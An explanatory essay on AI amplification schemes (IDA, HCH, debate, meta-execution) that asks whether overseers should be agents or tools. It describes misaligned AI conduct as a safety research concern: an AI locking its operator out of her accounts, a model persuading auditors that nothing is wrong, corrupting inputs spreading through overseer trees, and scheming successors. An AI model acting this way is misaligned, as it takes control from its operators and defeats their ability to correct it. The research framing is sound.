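# Can an overseer be a tool rather than an agent? The question in AI amplification schemes

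## How amplification works, and what "tool" and "agent" mean

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) is a proposed method for training AI systems to do work that no person could judge unaided. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano introduced it in the 2010s. It belongs to a family of methods in which an AI learns from the judgments of an *overseer*, the person or system whose answers or grades serve as the standard in training. The simplest overseer is one person, but in IDA it is a person with a team of AI assistants that improve with each round of training.

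The AI learns the overseer's mistakes, so it matters what kind of overseer it has. People might want an overseer who understands the task and cares how it turns out, or they might prefer something closer to a tool, with a limited set of responses that they can check in advance.

The need for amplification comes from a limit on human judgment. A teacher can grade an essay somewhat better than any she could write herself. But she can't reliably grade a proof she can't follow, and if she tries, her students learn to write proofs that look right to her. Ajeya Cotra, in her summary of Christiano's scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, describes a trade-off between two ways of training an AI. Developers can reward it for results in the world. It may then find methods that no human would have thought of, but the reward only approximates what the developers want, and a powerful system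 can earn a lot of reward by doing something they would hate. Or they can train the AI to copy an expert, one decision at a time. This is safer because the AI stays within the range of known human behaviour, but for the same reason it never gets much better than the expert. Christiano wanted the safety of copying without limiting the AI to roughly the expert's ability, so he proposed having it copy an expert who has a lot of help.

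### From one human to a strong assistant

Cotra's running example is a personal assistant. A human, H, does the job for a while, writing emails, booking meetings and ordering lunch. H then trains a model, A[0], to do what H would do. A[0] produces no ideas beyond H's, but it is fast, and H can run many copies at once.

H now takes on a harder version of the job and splits it up. One copy of A[0] looks for a time for the client's team meetings, another plans lunch, and another balances the client's budget. H reads their answers and decides. This process is called *amplification*. It makes an overseer more capable by letting it split a question and pass the parts to assistants. The group is slow and uses a lot of resources, but it makes better decisions than H alone.

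Then comes *distillation*, which means training one faster model, A[1], to reproduce what the whole group does. H gets copies of A[1] in place of A[0], takes on harder tasks still, and the developers distil the new group into A[2]. In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of the scheme, the recursion fits on one line:

A[n+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[n]))

H has no index in that formula. The human stays the same in every round and only the helpers change.

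AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, works in a similar way. Its neural network proposes promising moves, a search procedure plays many of them forward to find a better one, and the network then trains to predict the search's choice without searching. But the search in AlphaGo Zero is a fixed algorithm, whereas in IDA a person decides each time how to break up the question and what to make of the answers.

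Distillation loses some of the capability gained through amplification. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, describes each round as two steps forward and one step back. The loss is useful because it leaves the group much more capable than the model it trains, which gives the group a chance of catching the model if it misbehaves. In Christiano's scheme, the new model first learns by copying the group. The group then rewards it, questions it about its reasons, and occasionally audits one of its decisions in great detail.

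According to Cotra, the scheme works only if neither amplification nor distillation introduces aims that H does not share, and if at least some humans are capable enough that, with unlimited time, memory and helpers, they could eventually solve any problem an arbitrarily intelligent system could solve. The second condition is a very strong assumption. Her example also assumes that A[0] is already nearly as able as H, which a commenter on the post called misleading. A weaker A[0] would presumably need more rounds before its help was worth having.

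### A small tree

Ought, a non-profit that studied whether this kind of delegation works, gives concrete rules for the splitting step in *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*. A worker has 15 minutes for a task. She can answer it or put sub-questions to other workers, who each have 15 minutes and the same choice. In Ought's example, a worker who has to calculate 351 × 5019 can ask for 300 × 5019 as a separate question.

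Checking a claim in a long document is closer to real oversight. Suppose a city's water company claims in the opening summary of a 300-page report that its pumps used a fifth less electricity per litre in 2024 than in 2022. H has to decide whether the rest of the report supports the claim.

| Who answers | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| H | Does the report support the claim of a fifth less electricity per litre? | No. The fall was about a tenth. |
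| Assistant 1, for H | How much electricity did the pumps use in 2022 and in 2024? | 50 GWh in 2022 and 49.5 GWh in 2024, with East Hill station included. |
| Assistant 1a, for assistant 1 | Which pages give the pumps' electricity use? | Pages 212 to 215, going by the table of contents. |
| Assistant 1b, for assistant 1 | What totals do those pages give? | 50 GWh for 2022 and 44 GWh for 2024. |
| Assistant 1c, for assistant 1 | Does anything on those pages qualify the totals? | Yes. A footnote: the 2024 total, unlike the one for 2022, leaves out East Hill station, which used 5.5 GWh. |
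| Assistant 2, for H | How much water did all the stations pump, East Hill included? | 100 billion litres in 2022 and 110 billion in 2024. |
| Assistant 3, for H | If 50 GWh moved 100 billion litres and 49.5 GWh moved 110 billion, how far did electricity per litre fall? | From 0.5 to 0.45 watt-hours, or 10%. |

H can only think of asking assistant 2 about East Hill after reading assistant 1's reply. Nobody reads the whole report. Ought handles this with *pointers*, labels that stand for a piece of data without showing it, so H can pass the report along unopened and an assistant can open only the pages its question needs.

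The result depended on assistant 1, which nobody had told to look for footnotes. If it had sent back 50 and 44, the division would have given 0.5 and 0.4 watt-hours, and H would have confirmed the claim. An outside observer couldn't tell from this one question whether assistant 1 was following a rule such as "always ask whether anything qualifies a total" or asked because it was trying to find out whether the claim was true.

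### HCH, the ideal case

If the assistants were perfect copies of the human who consults them, and could consult copies themselves, the result would be what Christiano calls HCH. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano 2018), a man named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. HCH is a recursive acronym for the title. When Christiano first posted the text in 2016, he considered HCH his best precise definition of "a human's enlightened judgment", though one with plenty of problems.

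Evan Hubinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives a more compact version in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). He writes Amp(M) for the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. Developers train M to imitate Amp(M), which changes M and therefore Amp(M), so they train again. The process approaches a fixed point, M = Amp(M), which is HCH. No real training run gets there, since it would take infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite time. A developer could build the variant that Christiano writes as HCHᴾ, in which a prediction algorithm P predicts what the human would say after consulting HCHᴾ.

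Readers of the post asked how the recursion stops. It stops if Hugh answers the questions he can and breaks the rest into smaller ones. If he passes each question on unchanged, the recursion never stops and no work gets done. Another reader worried about strange fixed points, such as a machine that gives the same answer to every question because that answer brainwashes whoever reads it into repeating it. Christiano agreed that when the chain of questions never ends, more than one solution fits the definition, and that ruling out a bad one takes work.

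Nobody knows how much a finite tree could do. A reader asked Christiano about a tree with ten levels, in which each person has a day and can ask ten questions, for a total of over a billion person-days. Christiano thought that such a tree, with pointers, might start with no knowledge of calculus and get to general relativity, though he added that most people were less optimistic. The reader was unconvinced, because each person has only a day, which is too short to become fluent in calculus.

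### Tool and agent

The best-known distinction between tools and agents comes from *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, in which Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in 2012 why he would not recommend donations to the institute. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it. He reduced the difference to two sets of instructions, both of which begin by calculating which action would do best on some measure, given the data available. A tool then summarises the calculation for a user, while an agent carries out the action. On this account, a tool may misread a question, but there is no reason to expect it to trick anyone, because its instructions don't include bringing about any outcome.

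Not everybody accepted the distinction in those terms. *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* calls the same systems "non-self-modifying planning Oracles", an oracle being an AI that only answers questions. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that, in Karnofsky's example, so many drivers follow the routes on their screens that the display itself changes the traffic, so showing and doing are harder to separate than they look.

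Under a behavioural definition, a system is an agent if describing its goals predicts its behaviour better than describing its mechanism, regardless of its instructions. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called prediction from goals and beliefs the intentional stance. We can describe a thermostat as wanting the room at 20 degrees, but its wiring diagram gives the same prediction and also predicts what happens when somebody holds a match to the sensor. For a good chess player, the goal of winning predicts the moves far better than a description of the mechanism does. A goal description that merely fits the behaviour is not enough, since, as Karnofsky remarked, one could fit a utility function (a numerical score over outcomes) to any set of actions, including those of Google Maps.

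The two definitions give different results for a human who answers questions. Suppose assistant 1 in the tree is a person who takes in a question and sends back text. By Karnofsky's distinction she is a tool, because she displays her output and does not execute anything, such as switching off a pump. The behavioural definition makes her an agent, because anyone who knows that she wants to find out whether the claim is true can predict that she will check the footnotes here, and that in a report without footnotes she will look for the caveats somewhere else. No available description of her neurons gives that prediction. If she were only asked questions like "what is 44 divided by 110?", knowing her goals would add nothing to "she does the sum", and she would count as a tool on both definitions. How much of an agent a human overseer is therefore depends partly on the questions she is asked.

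The overseer may not count as a tool even on Karnofsky's terms. His tool has a calculation step that programmers can separate from what follows, and he allowed that an AI built by emulating a human mind might have no tool mode. More important, a driver can ignore a route from Google Maps, whereas an overseer's answer goes to another assistant or into training, usually without anyone reading it first. Karnofsky's tools looked safe partly because a person could decide whether to act on their output, and amplification removes that person in most cases.

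For oversight, then, it is more useful to define "agent" and "tool" by what explains a system's output than by the output's form. An agent is a system best explained as choosing actions because of the outcomes it wants, even if its only actions are answers. A tool returns an output for an input and does not act to bring about outcomes of its own.

### Aligned and corrigible

If an overseer is an agent, its aims may be good or bad. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Christiano defined alignment, specifically "intent alignment", as an AI trying to do what its operator wants it to do. This definition covers only motive, so an assistant who buys apples because he wrongly believes his employer wants them is aligned, even though he isn't very good at his job.

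Christiano uses *corrigible* broadly, for an AI that keeps its operator informed and in control and helps the operator correct it when something has gone wrong. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* describes corrigibility as alignment plus extreme caution about whether one is aligned. Caution matters in IDA because the chains of delegation are long, and a wish that passes through a hundred well-meaning assistants will probably be distorted unless they check back when they are unsure. Other researchers use the word more narrowly. In *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026), goals are corrigible if they allow changes that people request through designated channels.

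An AI can be aligned without being corrigible. Christiano's example is an AI that has an indirect definition of its operator's long-term values and pursues them effectively. Suppose the operator cares most that her grandchildren live well, and the AI correctly concludes that it would serve that goal better by running her company itself. It locks her out of the accounts. It is trying to do what she wants in the long run, and it may succeed, but she cannot stop it or find out whether it got her values right.

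### The overseer, the group and the distilled model

Three parts of IDA could each be either a tool or an agent, so there is no single answer to whether a tool or an agent does the overseeing.

The *single overseer* is one human, or one copy of an assistant, answering one question. A high-bandwidth overseer, a human who may look at as much of the task as time allows, has considerable freedom to act as an agent. A low-bandwidth overseer, which sees only inputs from a limited set, could function almost like a table of responses.

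The *amplified group* is H together with all the assistants, or in the ideal case the whole tree. Its behavior depends on how the members combine their answers, so it can pursue a goal that no member has. In an example from *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, an operator wants to raise YouTube's revenue. Some agents propose increasing views as a step towards that. Others competently pursue views without knowing what the views are for, and end up counting each one three times. Every member means well, so checking them one at a time would turn up nothing wrong, even though the group is working against its operator.

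The *distilled model* is the one people end up using. Training makes its outputs resemble the group's but doesn't determine why it produces them. Hubinger calls a model myopic if it chooses an output by some fixed standard, such as closeness to HCH's output, and non-myopic if it chooses an output for its consequences. A non-myopic model might make its answers simpler and less useful so that the human who consults it becomes easier to predict. It could do this even if every overseer it learned from were only a lookup table.

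Commenters on Cotra's post noticed that the method of distillation also changes what the single overseer has to do. The overseer is a passive template if the model learns by imitation, but an active judge if the model learns from rewards, in which case the model gains from any answer the overseer overrates. One commenter thought IDA safe when the model imitates the group and unsafe when it tries to maximise the group's ratings. An overseer's rare mistakes matter much more under ratings, because a model that maximises ratings is rewarded for finding them, while a model that imitates will reproduce them about as rarely as they occur.

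## The case that a human overseer is an agent and has to be one

H's job in IDA requires judgment. Requests arrive in ordinary language, so H has to work out what the client meant. H also decides which questions to pass on and which answers to believe, and the formula for the recursion doesn't specify how. If an agent is a system whose behavior is best explained by the outcomes it wants, then H is an agent, and IDA contains one before anyone has trained a model.

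Writers on amplification tend to assume that a human overseer is and must be an agent more than they argue for it. The closest thing to a plain statement is a requirement in William Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018). His high-bandwidth overseer may read as much of a task as time allows, between 15 minutes and a day for each input. She can also read what her assistants send back, and she takes on any request that someone can put into words. Saunders mainly asks that she be "trying to be helpful", and doesn't ask her to follow a procedure. The requirement still applies when the human is replaced. According to *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, readers should picture HCH with a corrigible assistant in each box instead of a person.

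Caring about the outcome matters a great deal when an overseer splits a question. To answer "What does the user want me to do?", an overseer could ask one assistant what the user values and another which action best serves those values. Saunders uses this reasonable-sounding split as an example of one that isn't corrigible, because it produces an action optimised for an approximate model of the user's values without anyone checking with the user. An assistant could end up running its operator's company for the sake of her grandchildren this way. An overseer who wants the user to stay in charge has a reason to reject the split. Saunders thinks developers could leave at least some problems of this kind for a high-bandwidth overseer to handle as they came up. A more restricted overseer would need the solutions in advance.

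H's agency may also pass to the models that learn from H. Wei Dai, who has questioned Christiano's scheme in detail, doubted that a model could predict a goal-directed person in a new situation without doing much the same goal-directed reasoning itself. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the source of the goal matters, because an assistant that pursues X because its user does, and drops X when she does, seemed to him less goal-directed than one that pursues X independently of her. But a network that developers trained once, while the user wanted X, will probably keep pursuing X after she changes her mind. Shah accepted this and said he had in mind a system that continues to learn from her.

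### What a person adds

The main argument for using an agent as the overseer is that it would give the system common sense. Saunders argues that if the individual overseers act like people, the whole system will approach problems roughly as people would. It will draw on what people know about each other's motives, and its solutions should be easier to understand and less likely to contain weird surprises.

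High-bandwidth overseers also have a practical advantage, because some version of IDA that uses them could run today, before anyone solves decision theory (the theory of how a rational agent should choose) or the problem of induction. A competent person with a good summary of the relevant factors can often make a good enough decision without a theory of decisions, at least if odd edge cases are rare. Saunders admits that this approach replaces the philosophical problems with difficult machine learning problems.

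The overseer's aims might not need to be very exact either. In a passage quoted in the FAQ, Christiano argues that even a vague understanding of people is enough to guess that they wouldn't approve of an AI killing its user. An assistant that starts with a slightly wrong idea of what people want will still tend to ask them and avoid manipulating them, and he expects these habits to bring it closer to the right idea. A fixed list of forbidden actions wouldn't improve in this way, because the argument depends on the assistant using its understanding of people in cases nobody listed.

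People also rely on tacit knowledge, which they can use on a whole task but can't state or apply piece by piece. A good translator often knows that a sentence sounds wrong without being able to say why. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Wei Dai applies this idea to safety. Christiano's scheme works only if people start with some notion of corrigibility and amplification preserves it. Dai points out that the details of that notion may also be tacit, stored in the connections of a large neural network (here, a brain) rather than in any rule the person could write down.

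If he is right, the scheme's safety depends on something that only a person looking at a whole task can supply. In the water company example, an experienced reader is useful because she might feel that 44 GWh looks low for a city that size and look for a footnote without being told to.

But relying on tacit knowledge makes a safety argument harder to make. If H can't state what corrigibility involves, nobody can inspect H's version of it for flaws or compare it with what the distilled model learned. Developers have to judge both versions by how H and the model behave in the cases they happen to try.

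### Why well-meaning overseers might train well-meaning successors

Common sense in the first overseer isn't much use if it disappears by the fiftieth round. The FAQ's answer is structured like a proof by induction, though nobody has proved it.

The base case is H, who is trying to help. For the inductive step, suppose that A[n] is also trying to help. Then H and a team of copies of A[n] all want to help, and together they can catch and punish subversive reasoning in A[n+1], the model they train. So A[n+1] will also try to help, and it can join the group that trains A[n+2].

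H does only a little of the inspecting and relies on the assistants' judgments for the rest, because H believes they are aligned. A fixed checklist could catch the kinds of subversion its writers had thought of, but each new model is more capable than the last and may find others. The argument therefore needs inspectors that are agents and want to catch subversion.

Rare audits can be enough if they come at random and the penalty is severe. The FAQ compares the model to someone who is 99% sure of getting away with tax evasion but still won't try it because the punishment is so terrible. With a 1% chance of getting caught, cheating has a negative expected value once the penalty is more than 99 times the gain. But this deterrent fails if the cheater can persuade the auditor that nothing is wrong, because the chance of getting caught then falls towards zero.

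The induction could also fail slowly. Suppose we could measure how much of what the user cares about survives each handover, and the figure was 99%. After 100 handovers, about 37% would be left. Christiano hopes that errors in corrigibility don't build up like this, because a somewhat corrigible agent wants to become more so. For example, an extremely cautious assistant wants to find out how its own caution might fail, and what it finds makes it more cautious. He also thinks that corrigibility has a simple core that should be easy to teach. The FAQ presents both claims as strong intuitions and says that he would be far more pessimistic about the whole agenda if they turned out to be wrong.

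Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of the scheme, disagrees. He thinks deference is unnatural for a mind, and that training for it is like training a superintelligence to believe that 51 is prime. Such a mind might be possible, but almost everything else it learns about numbers will conflict with that belief (51 is 3 × 17), and he expects most of what a capable mind learns to conflict with deference in the same way. This may be the most important disagreement about the induction. If Christiano is right, an imperfect start is good enough, but if Yudkowsky is right, the inductive step gets harder with each gain in intelligence and a well-meaning H doesn't help much.

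The inductive step has a second gap. A group can want to catch bad aims in its successor and still be unable to see them. Even if we know that the group does well on average across its tasks, it could still do badly on the one that matters, which is inspecting the model it is training now. Christiano's reply was to make inspection about half of the group's work and repeat it many times. A group that kept failing at inspection would then no longer do well on average, and if it missed a problem one time in ten, the next inspection would probably find it.

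Three tests in a row would all miss the problem one time in a thousand if the misses were independent. But if the group misses it because of a blind spot, the second and third tests share that blind spot.

### One bad copy

An agent that can understand any request can also come across something that changes what it wants. Such an attack could be a misleading philosophical argument or blackmail, to use Saunders's examples. It might also be the human equivalent of an adversarial example, an input that looks ordinary but makes a neural network fail badly. Saunders fears that an overseer who encounters an attack will try to sabotage the system and pass the attack on to others. The attack could be in the original question, or a copy of the overseer could stumble on it.

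With enough copies, even very rare accidents become likely. If each call to an overseer has a probability p of going wrong, and the calls are independent, the chance that at least one of n calls goes wrong is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Take p to be one in a million, which would be extraordinarily good for a person:

| Calls | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
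| 10,000,000 | over 99.99% |

To reduce the chance of any failure in a million calls to 1%, each call would have to fail no more than about once in a hundred million times. At the original rate, the ten-level tree that a reader described to Christiano, with over a billion person-days of work, would contain about a thousand failures.

How much this matters depends on the kind of failure. An overseer who gets a sum wrong sends one wrong number to the person who asked, who may notice. An overseer who has turned to sabotage can write a reply designed to corrupt its reader, who then does the same to the person above. Nine such replies are enough to get from the bottom of a ten-level tree to H. Each corrupted copy can also send its own assistants questions designed to corrupt them. The average failure rate is therefore what matters for ordinary mistakes, but the chance of even one failure matters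 for corruption because it can spread through the tree.

An overseer can also go wrong without an attacker or sabotage. The FAQ says an assistant might lead its operator to almost any conclusion through steps that she approves of one at a time. It calls this problem potentially severe but not fatal to the plan, partly because a very clever human assistant could do the same by accident. That is a fair defence if the aim is to do no worse than human help, but it is less reassuring if the operator's judgments also train the next model.

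### Voting, and when it fails

The first remedy is *reliability amplification*, which combines overseers that fail rarely and independently into a group that fails less often. The simplest method is to ask several copies and take the majority answer. The FAQ's example is an agent that answers correctly 80% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, the majority answer from three independent copies of that agent is right about 90% of the time, and from eleven copies almost 99% of the time.

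Voting works even better when failures are rare. Suppose three copies answer each of the million questions, and each copy fails one time in a million. A vote goes wrong only if at least two of the three fail on the same question, which happens about three times in a trillion. Voting requires three times as many answers, but it lowers the chance of at least one failure across the million questions from 63% to about 0.0003%.

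One condition is that something safe has to count the votes. If H reads all three replies and one of them is an argument that corrupts its readers, H is exposed to the attack however the vote goes. A simple program can compare numbers or yes-or-no answers without that danger, but it can't tell whether three essays agree.

The more serious condition is that the copies fail independently, which is unlikely for copies of one mind. Let q be the chance that a question contains something that would corrupt any copy who reads it. Voting can't bring the failure rate below q, because all the copies fail together on those questions. If q is one in a million, the chance of at least one failure over a million questions is 63% again, however many copies vote.

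And q may not stay small if somebody is trying to raise it. Suppose the water company puts a paragraph on page 214 of its report that would persuade any copy of assistant 1c that the footnote about East Hill doesn't matter. H asks three copies, or thirty, and they all report that nothing qualifies the totals, which makes the wrong answer look better supported. The company only has to find one argument that works, and it can test arguments on its own copy of the assistant before publishing the report. An overseer's failure rate on ordinary questions is therefore a very poor guide to how often it will fail on inputs chosen to mislead it.

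Christiano treats resistance to adversarial inputs as a separate problem, security amplification, where the goal is to build a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. Saunders reads him as believing that a high-bandwidth overseer is vulnerable enough to become misaligned after some number of rounds. But Christiano thought it might still be possible to make the final model safe with such overseers by training it specifically against its worst failures.

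Saunders also suggests using high-bandwidth oversight as a stopgap, for limited tasks over a limited time, while researchers prepare something better. The table above supports this, at least for accidental failures. A system has a 1% chance of such a failure in ten thousand calls, but would almost certainly have one in ten million. Developers would still need some way to tell how far they could push the system before it failed.

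### Handing the job to AI overseers

More recent proposals replace the human overseer with an AI but give it much the same role. In debate, a related method of oversight, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question and a judge picks the winner. Its designers try to arrange the game so that honesty wins even if the debaters care only about winning. But Shah has accepted that debate assumes a judge who wants to get at the truth, and he didn't see why that was a terrible assumption. The critic he was answering agreed about human judges but thought it was a wild assumption to make about an AI judge. Developers who use one generation of AI to judge the next would have to show that the judge wants to get at the truth.

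Joshua Clymer, another AI safety researcher, has defended handing more of the work to AI. People can't reliably tell good arguments about AI alignment from bad ones, so they can't just grade an AI's conclusions. Clymer would instead check whether the AI changes its mind in response to new evidence as reasonably as the most reasonable humans do. If it does and isn't seriously misaligned, he expects letting it reason for a long time to turn out about as well as letting people do the same work. A critic asked why good performance on tasks people can check should carry over to tasks they can't. Clymer's plan includes a final stage of training on tasks that are hard to check, and he thought the disagreement was mostly about whether that stage would work.

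This is the agent view applied to machines. People would trust the AI's answers because of how it reasons and what it is trying to do, much as H trusts assistants whose work H can't follow.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* gives a fuller list of what such an AI would need. The post uses "deferring" to mean letting AIs do virtually all the work of developing their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. These AIs must not be scheming against the people who rely on them. They must be aligned and competent on messy work that nobody can check well. They must also be wise, which includes having good judgment in areas with little or no feedback, where nobody could write down the right responses in advance.

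Redwood Research also has its own version of the induction, a "Basin of Good Deference", in which AIs that are aligned, wise and competent enough would make their successors more so while staying corrigible to some group of humans. This requires more than Christiano's basin, since an assistant can defer to people perfectly and still make a disastrous strategic choice. The post expresses fair confidence that something like the basin exists, but uncertainty about how it works and how hard it is to get into. It tentatively estimates a more than 90% chance that AIs with a good start would manage the risks, even with only about a month's lead over outside dangers. That estimate leaves out much of the difficulty, because the post mostly assumes that somebody has already dealt with scheming.

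Two of the post's practical suggestions are relevant to the problem of the bad copy. The first is to begin with AIs no more capable than top human experts, which the post says should be easier to oversee and less likely to scheme. The second, which it describes as expensive, is to have many different AIs check a piece of work when no single one can be trusted to do it well. Different AIs should help more than copies of one, since an argument that fools one model may not fool another. The benefit depends on how different the models are, and models that learned from similar data may well share weaknesses.

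Redwood Research suggests that if the AIs were trustworthy on everything except strategy, people could make the strategic choices until later AIs were good enough to make them. It doesn't expect this arrangement to last, because human work could quickly become too slow to compete.

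## The case for reducing the overseer to a fixed set of checked responses

Voting among copies of the overseer fails when every copy reads the same misleading paragraph. In October 2016 Christiano proposed dividing the work so that each overseer would see only a fragment, small enough that people could test in advance how she responds to it. *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* calls her a low-bandwidth overseer. The limit applies to both the question she starts with and her assistants' replies.

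Christiano considers a conversation over a text channel, where an attack is a sequence of messages that makes an overseer stop cooperating with the person at the other end, for example by lying or withholding useful information. Any model that learns from the overseer can inherit this weakness. Security amplification is meant to remove inherited weaknesses, but it doesn't address those the learning process adds, which Christiano leaves to other methods.

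The plan depends on having a measure, k, of how complex a question is. The group splits a question into simpler questions, and splits those again, until it reaches questions of complexity k₀, which are too simple to split. Let kᴬ be the complexity of the simplest attack on one overseer. Christiano hopes that kᴬ is greater than k₀, because then the group can split any attack into pieces that are too simple to be attacks.

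Say kᴬ is 60, and every split produces pieces at least 5 points simpler than the question. A question of complexity 64 becomes pieces of at most 59, which are all safe. The simplest attack on the group therefore has a complexity of at least 65. If developers build a second group whose members are groups of this kind, that minimum rises to 70. They can distil each group before building the next, so the computation required doesn't multiply with every round.

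Christiano lists five things that somebody has to supply to make this work:

1. a procedure for splitting questions;
2. a suitable measure of complexity;
3. an argument that every question above k₀ splits into strictly simpler ones;
4. an argument that every question below k₀ is safe;
5. an argument that a group behaves corrigibly if all its members do.

He offers a procedure, a measure he expects someone to replace, and partial arguments about splitting and the safety of simple questions. He leaves the claim about groups open, since well-meaning members can still form a group that works against its user.

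### Answering a question without reading it

Christiano's procedure, *meta-execution*, uses messages made of text and pointers to other messages or to copies of the overseer. With Ought's pointers, H can pass on a report without opening it. Christiano also puts the user's question behind a pointer. The first overseer sees something like "What should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]?", where the colours are pointers. Her four options are to open a pointer, create a new copy of the overseer, send a copy a message and read the reply, or finish by replying to whoever asked her.

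Messages can't be changed once they exist. When a copy answers a question, this creates a new copy who remembers the exchange, and the old copy remains available unchanged. An overseer therefore only has to work out a good reply, without needing to know who else relies on a piece of data before she alters it. Each question also comes with a budget, perhaps a billion operations. Opening or sending a message uses one operation, and an overseer who wants help must give up part of her budget to get it. If she runs out, she has to reply at once, even if only to explain that she needs more.

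In the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Christiano sketched how a group could work out what a sentence means this way. Suppose the footnote in the water company's report reads "The 2024 total leaves out East Hill." His method would go roughly as follows, with a different copy of the overseer in each row:

| What she sees | What she does |
|---|---|
| What does the sentence with the list of words [X] mean? | She tries every way of cutting the list in two and asks about both parts. One cut gives [a], the first three words, and [b], the rest. |
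| What are the likeliest meanings of the phrase with the list of words [a]? | She cuts [a] again and asks about the parts. |
| What does the word "total" usually refer to? | She replies: "The sum of some set of figures." |
| What are the likeliest meanings of the phrase with the list of words [b]? | After more cuts, she replies with a pointer, [n], to the meaning "does not count a certain place". |
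| What could a phrase meaning [m] followed by one meaning [n] mean, and how plausible is that? | She replies with a pointer, [r], to the claim that the thing in [m] has the property in [n]. |
| Does the claim [r] qualify the figure [t]? | She asks whether [r] is about [t], and whether it makes [t] incomplete. Both answers are yes, so she replies yes. |

The copy who sees the word "total" doesn't know which sentence it came from, and the copy who decides whether the footnote matters never sees its wording. If the company had put a persuasive paragraph in the footnote, she would get claims other copies had extracted from it, without the phrasing that made it persuasive.

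Christiano also considers a magic phrase, such as "not playing solitaire", that makes an overseer fail whenever she reads it. A group of her copies can represent the phrase as an assertion that somebody lacks a certain property, with pointers to the person and the property, so that no copy has to read the three words together. A copy might still produce the phrase herself while explaining something. He suggests that overseers vary their wording at random to make it hard for an attacker to force this.

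Bad arguments are harder to handle, because somebody eventually has to judge whether the conclusion follows. Christiano would have an overseer judge this through pointers where possible. Others would then review the steps she took instead of reading the argument. If an argument stayed convincing through every level of review, he isn't sure it would be right to call it unreasonable. But he accepts that if a plainly wrong argument stayed convincing in this way, it would be an obstacle that no number of rounds could remove.

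The method is also slow. Christiano sketched how it would interpret a sentence with two readings. The sketch reached one reading fairly directly, but to find the other, the group would probably have to search a very large database of usage or work through many nearby meanings. He didn't write out the full tree because it grows exponentially.

A reader, Donovan, asked whether the splitting mainly makes the group more capable, while the indirection of starting from "what should the agent do next?" instead of the user's question mainly makes it safer. That distinction seems fair, because an overseer who began by reading the question would already have been exposed to anything harmful in it.

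Christiano said his biggest uncertainty was whether meta-execution can work at all. He added that even if it does, it will be hard to tell whether it improves security. In a later note, he still found the general approach plausible but had concluded that meta-execution can't work on its own.

### Measuring complexity

Length would be a poor measure of complexity, since a page of zeros is harmless and a threat can be very short. Christiano uses probability instead. Imagine asking him to pick a question at random. He thinks of all the ways of picking questions that aren't actively malicious, chooses one of them at random, and follows it. He might produce a random string 5% of the time, and 2% of the time ask about an event in his life. Another 15% of the time he might sort all possible questions into a hierarchy and toss a coin at each branch, and he gives 80% to everything else. (His illustrative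 figures add up to 102%.) If µ(Q) is the probability that this process produces the question Q, the complexity of Q is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q)

Complexity is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. A question that comes up once in a million tries has a complexity of about 20 bits, and each additional bit halves the probability. A question is simple in this sense if a well-meaning person could easily have come up with it.

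Attackers don't pick questions this way, so Christiano extends the definition to any method of choosing them. If η(Q) is the probability of Q under another method, that method's complexity is the largest value of log (η(Q)/µ(Q)) over all questions. A method that makes some question a thousand times more likely than µ does, and no question more than that, has a complexity of about 10 bits. Complexity measures how much selection it would take to turn random questions into the attacker's.

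Another part of µ makes splitting useful. Half the time, the process generates a random question and then picks one of the subquestions that come up while answering it. Many questions can lead to the same subquestion. For example, "When did [a] happen?" comes up when answering both whether [a] helped cause the Great Depression and whether [a] was a result of the Spanish flu. A subquestion that comes up in many questions can be more probable, and therefore simpler, than any of those questions.

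Suppose each question has N subquestions, and let Q₁, Q₂ and so on be all the questions that lead to a subquestion Q′. To reach Q′ by this route, the process has to use the subquestion strategy, which has probability 1/2. It has to start from one of the Qᵢ, which has probability Σµ(Qᵢ), and then pick Q′ out of N subquestions, which has probability 1/N. Other strategies can only add to the total, so

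µ(Q′) > Σµ(Qᵢ) / 2N

Q′ is simpler than a question Q that led to it if µ(Q′) is greater than µ(Q). The bound guarantees this when Q contributes at most 1/(2N) of the total probability Σµ(Qᵢ). With 16 subquestions per question, 1/(2N) is 1/32, or 2⁻⁵. Someone who saw only the subquestion should therefore have at most a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original question. The subquestion has to discard about 5 bits of information about the original: 4 to account for the choice among 16 subquestions and 1 for the coin toss.

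Discarding 5 bits only guarantees that the subquestion is no more complex than the original question. Suppose 1,000 equally probable questions, each with a complexity of 40 bits, lead to the same subquestion. The bound makes the subquestion at least 1,000/32, or about 31, times as probable as any one of them, so it is almost 5 bits simpler. If only ten such questions led to it, the bound would allow it to be nearly 2 bits more complex than they are. An assistant who copies out the paragraph on page 214 and asks a colleague whether it is right has discarded almost nothing, so the bound doesn't protect the colleague.

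Christiano thinks the situation is somewhat better than the bound suggests, because a simple subquestion could also come up through other strategies. But the bound is conditional, and doesn't show that people can always find splits that discard enough. He also says this can't be the right definition of complexity, and he expects somebody to find a better one. He thinks a good definition would come with a way of splitting questions in which any small set of subquestions leads back to many different questions. A network with this property is called a small set expander.

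Nobody could calculate µ for an actual question either, so a working system would have to enforce a cruder limit, such as a maximum word count.

### How many questions people could test

People could test whether simple questions are safe. Christiano imagines the overseer as a thoughtful futurist or AI researcher whom colleagues have briefed on every problem they can think of. Testers then look for questions that would make her stop cooperating. One tester generating a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would produce about 200,000 a year, allowing for time off, and ten testers would produce 2 million.

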